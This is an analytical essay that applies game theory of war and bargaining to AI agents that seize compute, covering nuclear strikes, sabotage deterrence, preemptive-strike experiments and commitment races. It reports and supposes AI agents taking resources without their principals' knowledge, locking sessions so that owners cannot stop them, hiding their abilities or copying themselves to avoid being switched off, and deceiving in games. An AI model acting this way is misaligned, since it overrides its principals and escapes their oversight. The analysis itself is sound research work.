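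An AI agent can seize resources without the target or the taker knowing, and disclosure often takes months. A target that discovers the seizure late may wonder what else the taker has gained, and the taker can't answer accurately if it doesn't know what its own agent has done.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A nuclear weapon is probably the clearest example of a jump in power, and building one takes years, so rivals have time to consider a preventive attack. States have deliberately attacked the nuclear programmes of four countries:

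- Germany, whose supply of heavy water from occupied Norway the Allies attacked in 1943
- Iraq, whose reactor Israel bombed in 1981, and whose facilities Iran and the United States also attacked
- Syria, whose reactor Israel bombed in 2007
- Iran, whose unfinished power reactor Iraq bombed in the 1980s, and whose enrichment sites Israel and the United States bombed in 2025

None of the four is known to have built a weapon. Ten other countries did, and nobody bombed their programmes before they succeeded. So four of the 14 programmes were attacked, or 29%. Governments also seriously considered attacking at least three of the other ten. The United States considered strikes on China in the early 1960s and on North Korea in 1994, and India considered one on Pakistan in the 1980s. Including these three raises the share to half. Both figures would be lower if the count included countries that gave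 up their programmes without being attacked, such as Sweden and South Korea.

Most nuclear programmes therefore went ahead without an attack, even though the change in power was enormous. Under Powell's condition, one explanation is that war with the Soviet Union or China would have destroyed too much to be worth fighting, even to prevent a very large shift. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps found that between 1941 and 2000 states were more likely to attack a programme, or to consider it, when they had fought the other country before, when its government was highly autocratic and when the two had divergent foreign policy interests. A country's gain in power seems to alarm others mainly when they already have some reason to fear that country.

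The attacks had different consequences. Iraq was at war with Iran in 1981 and didn't strike back at Israel, but it expanded its nuclear work in secret. Syria didn't retaliate either, perhaps because Israel refused to acknowledge the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for the Syrian government to do nothing. Iran responded to the attacks of June 2025 by firing missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed within two weeks, but by March 2026 Iran and the United States were fighting again, and Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. So data centres are already military targets, although Iran wasn't trying to stop anyone from building a more powerful AI.

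These cases are evidence about fear of a rival's future strength, but they provide little evidence about how targets respond to theft, because a country that builds a reactor takes nothing from its neighbours. If it had seized the uranium from one of them, that neighbour would have had a grievance as well as a fear, and might have been more likely to attack.

### Threats of sabotage between AI powers

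Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict something similar for AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Since every state expects this, none should try.

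*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a regime of this kind may be the default. It describes a ladder of escalation in which states could start with cyberattacks, go on to corrupting a rival's models, and in extreme cases destroy data centres or the AI chip supply chain. They might do so because they feared a rival's power or feared that the rival would lose control of its own system. Ideally the threat would be enough, and each state would hold back to avoid provoking the others.

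MAIM relies on the same temptation to attack early that makes Powell's two sides fight. Fear of a preventive attack is meant to prevent the shift in power that would lead to one. In Debs and Monteiro's model, this works if the shift is visible. It is less clear that it works for the kind of progress that Fearon's 1996 model describes. If AI improves smoothly, no single step may be worth a risky act of sabotage, so a leading state could keep taking small steps until its rivals could no longer stop it. Sabotage may also come too late if AI improves in a jump. MAIM therefore needs a stage at which the danger is already plain and the project is still vulnerable.

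Mueller's chapter on deterring such attacks, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than what it can really do. A government might attack to stop a superweapon that was never possible. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, gives a framework of factors that affect this risk. The newsletter Import AI sums up the answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". On this view, warning a government about the power of AGI may also give it a reason to attack.

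Mueller also sees practical difficulties. An attacker can choose among laboratories, chip factories, power lines, software and researchers, so protecting most of them helps little if the rest are exposed. Some attacks would cost so little that they would be worth trying even with a small chance of success. Threats of retaliation are poor at deterring sabotage that a state can deny. But he doubts that China would necessarily want to attack. It might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work, then steal the results and put them to better use. In that case, sabotage would only delay the work it hoped to copy.

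*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* offers an alternative to MAIM that relies on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience. They want the United States to prepare for whatever course AI development takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Under Powell's condition, a state that can withstand a rival's gains faces a smaller Δ and has less reason to attack. Resilience also doesn't require a state to know what its rivals are doing.

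Brundage doesn't rule out threats, but he would attach them to agreed safety and security standards. A state that broke the standards would first face trade measures or lose access to advanced chips, and other states would consider force only in extreme cases. States would know in advance what counts as a violation, whereas under MAIM they might have to guess which of their projects a rival would regard as a bid for dominance.

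An AI agent could make that guess harder. Suppose an agent at an American company seized a large amount of compute in several countries to finish a training run. Chinese officials might read this as the start of a bid for dominance, even if nobody in the United States had ordered it. Whether they responded with sabotage would depend on how much power they thought the compute would bring and whether they believed the American explanation.

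### Bargaining between humans and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the same theory to conflict between people and AI systems with broadly human abilities. He thinks the usual causes of war would be especially strong. People find it hard to measure what an AI system can do or to work out how it reaches its decisions, so each side could easily misjudge the other. The system's abilities might also grow quickly and in jumps, in which case neither side could rely on a deal made beforehand.

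To illustrate the second argument with invented numbers, suppose people would win a contest with an AI system with probability 0.95 this year but only 0.6 next year, so that Δ is 0.35. If both sides are patient, people do better to act now if the contest would destroy less than 26% of what is at stake. Switching off a single system usually destroys far less than that, so even a much smaller rise in its power would give people reason to act now. A system that understood this and had aims it wanted to keep pursuing would have a reason to hide its abilities or seize compute early, either of which would make people more afraid of it.

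Goldstein's proposed remedies include measuring AI abilities better and limiting how fast they improve. Both follow from the models, since measurement makes a shift in power visible and a limit keeps it small. He also proposes letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions. That could help if the institutions could hold a stronger party to its promises, but a system powerful enough to cause the problem he describes might also be powerful enough to ignore them.

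This argument assumes an AI system that has lasting aims, can understand an offer, and would rather accept it than fight. Today's agents do not fit this description well. OpenAI stopped using the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack and did not need to bargain with it first. The argument would be much more relevant if an agent used stolen compute to run copies of itself beyond its developer's control. Each machine it took would make it harder to switch off, so people would have good reason to act before it took another.

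## Fear of moving second, and short decision times

In a preemptive attack, unlike a preventive one, a side strikes because it expects the other to attack very soon. Neither side has to be growing stronger or want anything the other has. A fight can start simply because whoever strikes first does better and both sides know it.

### The householder and the burglar

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Schelling (1958) asked whether fears of this kind can feed on each other until two sensible people fight for no other reason. In the version printed in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may suspect that the burglar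 thinks so. Either could then shoot in self-defence, even though the other would have fired only for the same reason.

It seems natural that suspicion should grow with each round of "he thinks that I think". Schelling built a small game to check this. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, being surprised is worth −h, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also has a known probability P of attacking when it would do better not to, perhaps through a technical fault or an officer who loses his head. A side that holds back can expect (1 − P) − Ph, and a side that attacks can expect (1 − P)h. Holding back is therefore better as long as

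P < 1 − h

A side can tolerate up to a 50% chance that the other will attack by mistake when h = 0.5, but only a 10% chance when h = 0.9.

If P is below the threshold for both sides, they hold back, and the risk of war is no higher than the initial risk of error. If either side's P is above it, the other side attacks in self-defence, and the error-prone side, knowing this, attacks too. Fear therefore has no effect on behaviour until it reaches the threshold. At h = 0.9, a rise in the risk of error from 9% to 11% would turn a stable peace into certain war, so an observer might have very little warning.

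A side can also gain by making itself less able to surprise the other. Schelling compares the two sides to business partners who don't quite trust each other and put separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. By the same reasoning, Alder might benefit from paying to make Birch's account more secure.

In Baliga and Sjöström's game, a high cost of conflict makes aggression a strategic substitute, but they note that this result depends on the target having a chance to concede. If a surprise attack led straight to conflict, high costs and a large first-mover advantage could make aggression a strategic complement.

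### When no division satisfies both sides

Powell gives a condition, which he credits to Fearon, for when the advantage of striking first rules out any peaceful division. Suppose Alder would win a fight with probability p + f if it struck first and p − f if Birch did, and fighting destroys a share d of what they are fighting over. Alder will accept no share smaller than (p + f)(1 − d), because it could get that much by striking. Birch will accept no share smaller than (1 − p + f)(1 − d). These two minimum shares add up to more than the whole when

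2f(1 − d) > d

At d = 0.2, f must exceed 0.125, so for two equally strong sides, striking first must raise the chance of winning from 50% to more than 62.5%.

At f = 0.15, either side could expect 0.52 by striking first, so even an equal split would not satisfy both. The side struck would get 0.28. If each were equally likely to strike first, each could expect 0.40, so both would do better with an equal split if they could commit to it. Powell therefore treats this as a commitment problem. A side that keeps talking gives the other a chance to strike, which has the same effect as a sudden shift in power.

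The condition can never hold if fighting destroys half or more of the value, because f can't be larger than 0.5. But the formula assumes that the damage is the same whoever strikes first. A strike that disarms the other side spares the attacker much of the damage, so a very destructive war could still begin with a preemptive strike. Schelling was therefore more concerned with protecting each side's weapons than its people. Two gunfighters who are both sure of living long enough to shoot back have little reason to draw first. As with preventive attacks, sabotage that destroys little is the greater worry, because at d = 0.02, an f of just over 0.01 would be enough.

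A smaller first-strike advantage can still do harm by narrowing the range of splits that both sides would accept. At d = 0.2 and with no first-strike advantage, two equally strong sides would both accept any split that gave each between 40% and 60%. At f = 0.1, the range shrinks to between 48% and 52%. The Game Theory 101 course page *Preemptive War* points out that such narrowing can contribute to other types of war. When the range is narrow, a side that slightly misjudges what its opponent will accept is more likely to ask for too much.

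### How rare preemptive wars have been

The political scientist Dan Reiter tested the idea against history in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995). He counted a war as preemptive if the attacker struck mainly because it believed it would soon be attacked. This excluded wars over territory and wars to stop a rival's long-term rise. Of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, only three met this standard: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. These three also had other causes.

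Three in 67 is about 4%. One explanation is that first-strike advantages are seldom large enough to outweigh the costs of war. Reiter emphasises that a state that attacks first also looks like the aggressor and may lose foreign support, a political cost that the formula leaves out. In October 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, learned hours in advance that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. She refused to order an air strike because Israel would need American help afterwards. Israel suffered heavy losses in the first days but received that help.

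This restraint would not apply to an AI agent that ignores its principal's losses, so Reiter's low figure may be less accurate for agents than for governments.

The count also depends on judging why leaders acted, which historians still dispute for 1914. Counts that combine preemptive and preventive wars are much higher, at 19% to 33% of 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars. If Reiter is roughly right, nearly all the wars in these combined counts were preventive, and governments have more often gone to war because they feared a rival's future power than because they expected an imminent attack.

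Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) gives the advantage of moving first a larger role. It argues that much of the harm is indirect. Governments that want to preserve surprise hide their grievances and preparations, so their opponents don't realise how close they are to war. In October 1950, for example, China secretly moved a large army into Korea, and American commanders kept advancing towards it. Reiter's method would miss a war that began this way unless the attacker also feared an imminent attack.

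Precautions may also explain part of the low count. The nuclear powers spent heavily on submarines that could survive a surprise attack, which suggests they thought the danger was real. A low rate among states that took such precautions doesn't show that the rate would be low among actors that took none.

### Strikes in the laboratory

Experiments can remove most motives for fighting other than fear. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) gave each of two people 1,500 yen and a button. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, cost the other person 1,000 yen and disabled the other's button. If neither pressed within the time limit of about a minute, both kept all their money.

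*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a later study of the same game using different methods, reports that almost half of the participants pressed the button. When only one person in each pair had a working button, and so had nothing to fear from the other, just one of 26 pressed it. Nearly everyone who pressed did so within the first second.

Staying passive is best for the pair, but not for a player who expects the other to press. *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic's thesis on these experiments, is therefore only partly right to call it the choice that maximises a player's benefit. If two players who both press are equally likely to be first, a player does better on average by pressing once the chance that the other will press exceeds about 18%. Almost half of the participants pressed, so someone who guessed the true rate would have earned more on average by pressing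 too.

The 2017 experiment used lower stakes with 176 students at Hokkaido University. Each started with 1,000 yen, and a strike cost the victim 500. Pressing now paid only if the other player's chance of pressing exceeded one third, and 19.3% pressed. Since the actual rate was below the threshold, the strikers' fear cost them money on average. The experimenters had grouped participants by their taste in paintings, and the rate was the same whether or not the partner belonged to the same group. Men pressed more often than women, 30% against 5%. All the participants had a working button, so this experiment did not repeat the earlier comparison that had separated fear from spite.

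In both experiments, some people struck and others didn't, whereas Schelling's model predicts that both sides strike or neither does. The simplest explanation is that people expect different things of their partners. Strong feelings don't necessarily lead to strikes. In the first of three experiments in *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023), people who faced a possible threat from another group felt intense fear and hope, but their preemptive behaviour didn't change.

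In the first-strike game of Abbink and de Haan (2014), *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, two players build up earnings over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other at any time. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can't strike back. The striker gains no money, so a player who cared only about money and trusted the other to do the same would never strike. Across four versions of the game, Abbink and de Haan found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust made players considerably less hostile. Up to 80% of players struck in the worst case, according to *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019).

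This later paper adds weapons to the game. In each of 12 rounds, players could buy a "rocket" for one Australian dollar, and the player with more rockets could pay A$1.50 to strike and knock out the other. If both had the same number, a strike knocked out both. The 228 participants played in pairs under four sets of rules.

| Rules | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|---|
| Each player sees the other's rockets | 29 | 44.8% |
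| Rockets are hidden | 29 | 10.3% |
| Visible rockets, and one player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70.0% |
| As in the row above, but the players can also trade | 26 | 26.9% |

When rockets were visible, one player got ahead in 17 pairs. Nine of those players struck at once and four struck later. When rockets were hidden, one player got ahead in 16 pairs, and none of those pairs ended in a strike. A player who can't see the other side's rockets doesn't know whether a strike would disarm the opponent or destroy the attacker. Secrecy had the opposite effect in Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden build-ups, so secrecy about a defence and secrecy about a threat may need different treatment.

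Abbink and colleagues attribute the strikes mainly to fear, which is probably right, but some players may have struck to save money. A player who is ahead can't be knocked out that round, and can stay ahead by buying another rocket every round. That costs A$1 a round, whereas a strike costs A$1.50 once. Three other players struck in the last round, when they had nothing left to fear or save, which looks more like spite.

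Players in these games gained only safety by striking or, at most, savings on rockets. A seizure adds greed as a motive, because the taker gets the resource. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment designed to separate fear from greed, in which individuals and groups of three faced each other in every combination. It builds on earlier findings that people are greedier when they belong to a group and more fearful when they face one. Companies and governments are groups facing groups, so they may have more of both motives than two students at separate computers. They also have more to lose and can usually talk first, which should make them more careful. The effect of trade is encouraging for companies such as OpenAI and Hugging Face, which were already doing business with each other when the agents attacked.

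### What machine speed changes

An attack by software can be over in minutes, but its speed matters only relative to the speed of the defence. Suppose Alder's agent needs ten minutes to lock Birch out of its own systems. If Birch's staff take an hour to react, striking first gives Alder an almost complete victory. If Birch has a program that reacts in ten seconds, most of the attack fails. The first-strike advantage stays about the same if both sides become ten times faster, but grows if only attacks speed up.

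Birch therefore has good reason to automate its defence, but doing so brings a danger that Schelling analysed in warning systems. A side that responds to weaker signals catches more real attacks but also responds to more false alarms. If its response is itself an attack, the other side has more to fear and lowers its own threshold for responding. In this case, Schelling did find that fears can build on each other step by step.

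In the symmetric case, each side's expected payoff is (1 − A)²(1 − B)², where A is the probability that a side attacks deliberately and B is the probability that it attacks on a false alarm. With A = 0.02 and B = 0.05, this is about 0.87. If both sides gave up their warning systems, B would be zero and the payoff would rise to 0.96. Neither side will give up its system alone, because it would then be easier to surprise and would still be exposed to the other side's false alarms. Abolishing warning systems is also bad advice if a successful surprise attack is worth more than peace, because the sides then need some protection against deliberate attack.

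Schelling remarks that the risk of false alarm is a risk per unit of time, and speed could do the most harm by raising this risk. Suppose a program checks for an attack once a second and wrongly detects one in every million checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% in a day and 45% in a week. A person who checked once an hour with the same error rate would have a false alarm in about one week in 6,000. Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a program that checks much more often than a person needs a far lower error rate per check to be equally safe.

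People can also use time to doubt an alarm. In 1983 a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm and did not report an attack. He later said he had guessed. Abbink and colleagues write that he averted full nuclear war, which seems too strong, because his superiors would still have had to decide whether to fire. But under an automatic rule to respond to five missiles, nobody could have stopped the response by judging the alarm to be false.

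The attack on Hugging Face shows why a slower response can help. The two companies were able to take days to work out what had happened. A program that struck back at the first sign of intrusion might have hit one of the bystanders whose accounts the agents had used, and that bystander would then have had a reason to strike back.

### A wargame and a market crash

There is little direct evidence about what happens when automated systems confront each other at high speed. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also varied how much autonomy they gave their systems in order to signal resolve. A player who hands more control to machines for this purpose also leaves people less time to prevent a mistake.

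Some of RAND's conclusions go beyond what happened in the game. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. It also suggests that manned systems may deter better than unmanned ones. This resembles the argument that a garrison can serve as a tripwire because attacking it would kill soldiers, whereas destroying a machine kills nobody.

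The wargame shows how speed could lead to an escalation that the players didn't intend, but a single game can't show how often this would happen, and there was no matching game with slower systems to compare it with. The results also depend on what the designers and players assumed about machines that, in 2020, were partly hypothetical. The study describes itself as exploratory, which seems right.

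CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists "flash war", a rapid, unintended war between machines, among the risks people expect from military AI. The name recalls the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Unlike the wargame, the crash was a real chain of automated reactions, which the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed in a joint report later that year.

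According to the regulators, an investment company's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within a fraction of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This reselling raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster.

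At 2.45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. Some shares continued to trade at absurd prices, as low as one cent or as high as $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The cause of the crash is still disputed. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that prosecutors said had contributed to it.

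The crash shows that programs can push each other into an outcome that nobody chose, and that a very short pause can interrupt the process. It resembled the fear of moving second in one way, since a trader who expected prices to keep falling was better off selling before the others. But nobody was trying to disable anyone else, and no program was choosing whether to retaliate. The exchange could also halt trading in the contract for everyone at once, and the exchanges could undo many of the worst trades.

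A pause is much harder to arrange between opponents. If Birch alone stops its automated defence so its staff can investigate, it gives Alder the chance to strike first. The data centre could solve this by freezing both accounts for an hour. Two governments have no such authority above them, so they would have to agree on a pause in advance and check that the other side's programs would really stop. Schelling saw a similar difficulty with warning systems. An inspector can count radar stations but can't easily see the rule that will determine how readily a side acts on an alarm, and that rule is easy to change.

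## Seizures that cannot be undone: commitment and reversibility

An opponent cannot rely much on a rule that is easy to change, so a side sometimes does better to make its rule, or its hold on a resource, impossible to change. This is a commitment, because the side can no longer back down. A commitment can end a dispute if the other side sees it in time, but if both sides commit at once, they can destroy what they both wanted.

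### Giving up the option to retreat

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a house worth $20,000 to a buyer. The seller knows this, so the buyer won't get it for $16,000 just by insisting that he will pay no more. But if the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in all, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

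Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance". Before an accident, one party may lose the ability to prevent it sooner than the other does. A driver who speeds up until he can't stop has left that last chance to the other driver, who has to yield if he realises what has happened.

An agent can seize a resource in a way that its owner cannot undo. Suppose Alder's agent fills a block of processors that Birch also needs, then changes the settings so that nobody at Alder can end the session before the job is done. Threatening Alder is now useless, because Alder can't release the processors. Birch must either find other machines or force the session to end.

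This only works if Birch knows about the settings. According to Schelling, a commitment that the other side can't see is a needless surrender of flexibility. If Birch believes that Alder could still release the block, it may threaten to cut off its services to Alder and then feel bound to do so. An agent that takes a resource quietly over a weekend therefore gets the danger of a commitment without its main benefit.

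The taker must still leave the target better off than it would be if it fought. Others can often weaken or cancel a commitment. The seller of the house could pay the third party to cancel the bet. Birch could ask the data centre to end the session, or offer to move Alder's job to other machines, which would let Alder give up the block without seeming to back down.

### When both sides can bind themselves

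Schelling also imagines two people who bargain by letter, where an offer binds its author as soon as he signs it. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, which would bind them to incompatible positions. The economist Vincent Crawford first analysed this danger formally in 1982.

*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) presents a simplified version of Crawford's game. Two sides each demand a share of a resource worth 1. If the demands add up to more than 1, each side finds out what it would lose by backing down. With probability q it would lose more than the whole resource, and otherwise it would lose nothing. If both would lose more than the whole resource, neither backs down and nobody gets anything. For every q there is an equilibrium in which both sides end up with nothing with probability q².

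To see why sensible people would risk this, take the version in which both sides learn both costs before deciding whether to back down. Suppose an agreement would give Alder a share s, but Alder considers demanding almost everything. If backing down turns out to be free, Alder can still accept s. If it can't back down, it gets almost everything when Birch is free to give way, and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth about

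(1 − q)s + q(1 − q)

which is more than s whenever s is less than 1 − q. In any agreement, at least one side has a share of half or less. So if q is below one half, somebody always wants to gamble and no agreement is stable. At q = 0.3, a side with half the resource can raise its expected share from 0.50 to 0.56 by demanding everything. But if both do so, they end in deadlock 9% of the time and each expects only about 0.455.

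In this game the sides don't choose how firmly they bind themselves. *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) lets each side decide whether to make an irrevocable commitment at a small cost c. In a simplified version, each side can either wait or commit to taking everything. If one commits, it gets everything. If both wait, they split the resource, and if both commit, they get nothing. In one equilibrium, each side commits with probability 1 − 2c. At c = 0.01, each commits 98% of the time, and both commit 96% of the time. In two other equilibria, one side always commits and the other always gives way, but each side would rather be the one that commits.

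Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 version allows commitments to fail. This removes the peaceful equilibria, because if the other side's commitment may fail, it is worth trying to make one of your own. In the simplified game, if an attempt succeeds with probability q and a failed attempt leaves a side free to negotiate, then trying to commit is always better as long as c is below q(1 − q)/2. Both sides therefore try, and they clash with probability q². At q = 0.9, they clash 81% of the time, and each side can expect less than a tenth of the resource.

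So in this model, conflict is nearly certain when commitments are easy to make and effective, but small changes to the assumptions can prevent it. Ellingsen and Miettinen assume that a commitment is equally likely to succeed however much a side demands. Dutta objects that a larger demand makes the other side more likely to stand firm, because it has less to gain by conceding. When he adds moderate penalties for backing down, which both sides learn almost exactly, this effect often removes the risk of deadlock, and always does if both face the same penalty. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, studies repeated bargaining in which the penalty for backing down grows with the amount a side concedes. Bargainers who know each other well then agree at once.

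The outcome also depends on the timing of commitments. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes that the 2008 result assumes the sides can try to commit only before negotiations begin. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments last for a while and then lapse at random. The sides start with incompatible demands and settle when one commitment lapses, so they lose time rather than the whole resource. Tatur finds in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* that if both sides' commitments are very likely to fail, the outcome approaches an ordinary negotiated compromise.

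Seizures by AI agents could fit either kind of model. If releasing the processors would merely embarrass Alder, it faces a moderate penalty for backing down, and the more hopeful models apply. If its agent has locked the session before talks begin, the 2008 model is closer. A dispute among many parties may be easier to settle if they don't all have to agree. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that commitments can cause waste when a decision must be unanimous but never do so under majority rule, presumably because the others can leave out anyone who demands too much.

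People in a laboratory learned to avoid incompatible commitments. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which a proposer and a responder divided 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one treatment, both could first commit to a minimum share that they could not later lower. Theory predicts a lopsided agreement in which the responder commits to 10 euros and the proposer makes no commitment and settles for 2. Instead, both committed to about half, and in the late rounds they lost almost no money, while pairs who played without commitments still lost a significant amount.

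Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain this. There is also an obvious fair way to divide twelve euros. Two agents that bind themselves to different ideas of fairness could do much worse.

### Commitment races between AI agents

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how the choice they face came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other. Each therefore has a reason to commit early, before it has thought carefully or learned much about the other. An agent can gain this advantage even before anyone has announced a commitment, since another agent that predicts the commitment may already yield to it.

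In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems both commit early on to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than one's share under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. When they meet years later, this difference leads them to war.

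Such a war could start from a small disagreement. Suppose Alder values processors in proportion to its share and Birch by the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives Alder 66.7%, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 61.8% and Birch 38.2%. If Alder's agent insists on the Nash share and Birch's on the Kalai–Smorodinsky share, their demands add up to 104.9% of the processors, and both sides could lose everything over an excess of less than 5%.

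One objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats, so AI systems may not either. Kokotajlo replies that people can't bind themselves for life on a whim, whereas software may be able to do so by altering its own code. Software may also be harder to retaliate against and less constrained by concern for its reputation. Another objection is that an agent foolish enough to rush into such a commitment would be too foolish to be dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but doesn't want to count on it. He holds these claims weakly and isn't certain that the problem is big.

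Today's agents probably can't bind themselves for long, because their principals can switch them off or retrain them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) mentions that people might try to reprogram agents' preferences, which would undo a commitment much as paying the third party to cancel the buyer's bet would. But an agent that nobody is watching is in effect committed until somebody checks on it. Alder's agent goes unchecked for a whole weekend, which is more than long enough for two programs to clash.

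*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argued that an agent could escape a commitment race by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the proposal might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

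Refusing only some of the time could also achieve that, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested. If Birch accepts Alder's demand for 66.7% with a probability slightly below 0.927, Alder can expect slightly less than 61.8%, so Alder gains nothing by asking for more than Birch thinks fair. The deal then fails about 7% of the time instead of always.

### Commitments that depend on the other side's

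An agent can also commit to holding back if the other does the same. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that such commitments can make cooperation stable even in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side otherwise does better by betraying the other. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how programs could make such commitments by reading each other's code.

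Suppose Alder and Birch both use a program that claims nothing if the other side's program is identical, and otherwise claims everything. Each then gets half of the processors. If Birch switches to a greedier program, Alder's program will detect the difference and claim everything too, so Birch does worse. Neither side has to commit first, because each program's behaviour depends on the other's.

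Exact matching is fragile because one extra space in Birch's code would lead to a clash. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes later programs that cooperate whenever they can prove that the other program will cooperate in return, even if its code is different. It also reports that language models in such games have both cooperated and deceived.

Reading the code may not be enough if the sides have private information, such as how much a fight would hurt them. A side may not want to reveal this to someone who could exploit it. In 2023, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton addressed this problem by making disclosure conditional as well. Alder's program discloses Alder's private information only if Birch's program will do the same for Birch's and won't exploit what Alder discloses. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that two sides able to make such commitments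 can reach efficient outcomes even though they start with private information.

This solves the race in principle, but it is hard for real agents to put into practice. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical, and that their ways of implementing commitments may be incompatible. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that a side may be unable to inspect the other's code fully, or may find that the code has changed since the inspection. Inspection is even harder with a large language model, because most of its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can read as rules. Even if both programs are transparent, they can still be committed to different ideas of a fair division.

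A waiting period requires less. If a commitment became binding only an hour after its announcement, and either side could withdraw in the meantime, Alder and Birch would have time to notice that their demands clash. Each might then hold out for the other to withdraw first, but neither would have bound itself without knowing about the clash.

Another approach is to make clashes less harmful when they happen. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer call an arrangement a safe Pareto improvement if it is guaranteed to leave no side worse off. For example, Alder and Birch might agree that whenever their agents would have wrecked each other's jobs, the data centre will suspend both jobs instead. The agents must still choose as they would if the damage were real, because the guarantee fails if milder clashes make them more willing to clash.

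### What it takes to undo a seizure

Reversibility is how completely, quickly and easily people can restore the earlier state of affairs. Even when a resource is easy to return, reversibility also depends on what the agent learned or copied while holding it, because the agent may keep that after returning the resource.

| | Can the taker return it? | Time needed | Cost of undoing it | What remains afterwards |
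|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed compute | The processors, but not the hours | Minutes | The interrupted job | Any model or result that the taker produced |
| Spent money | An equal sum, if the taker has it | Days to years | Tracing, legal fees and interest | Whatever the taker bought |
| Stolen data | The files, but not the secrecy | Minutes for files, perhaps never for copies | Finding copies and replacing passwords | What people and models have learned |
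| A public promise | The words, but not the reputation | Minutes | Lost credibility | The audience's memory |

If Birch's job could wait, Alder could fully compensate it for the lost hours with equal time later. If Birch missed a deadline, Alder could not make up for it by providing more processors on Tuesday. If Alder trained a model over the weekend, it would still have the model after returning the processors, although a court could order Alder to delete it. Similarly, in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo company Everalbum to delete algorithms it had built using customers' photos without proper consent.

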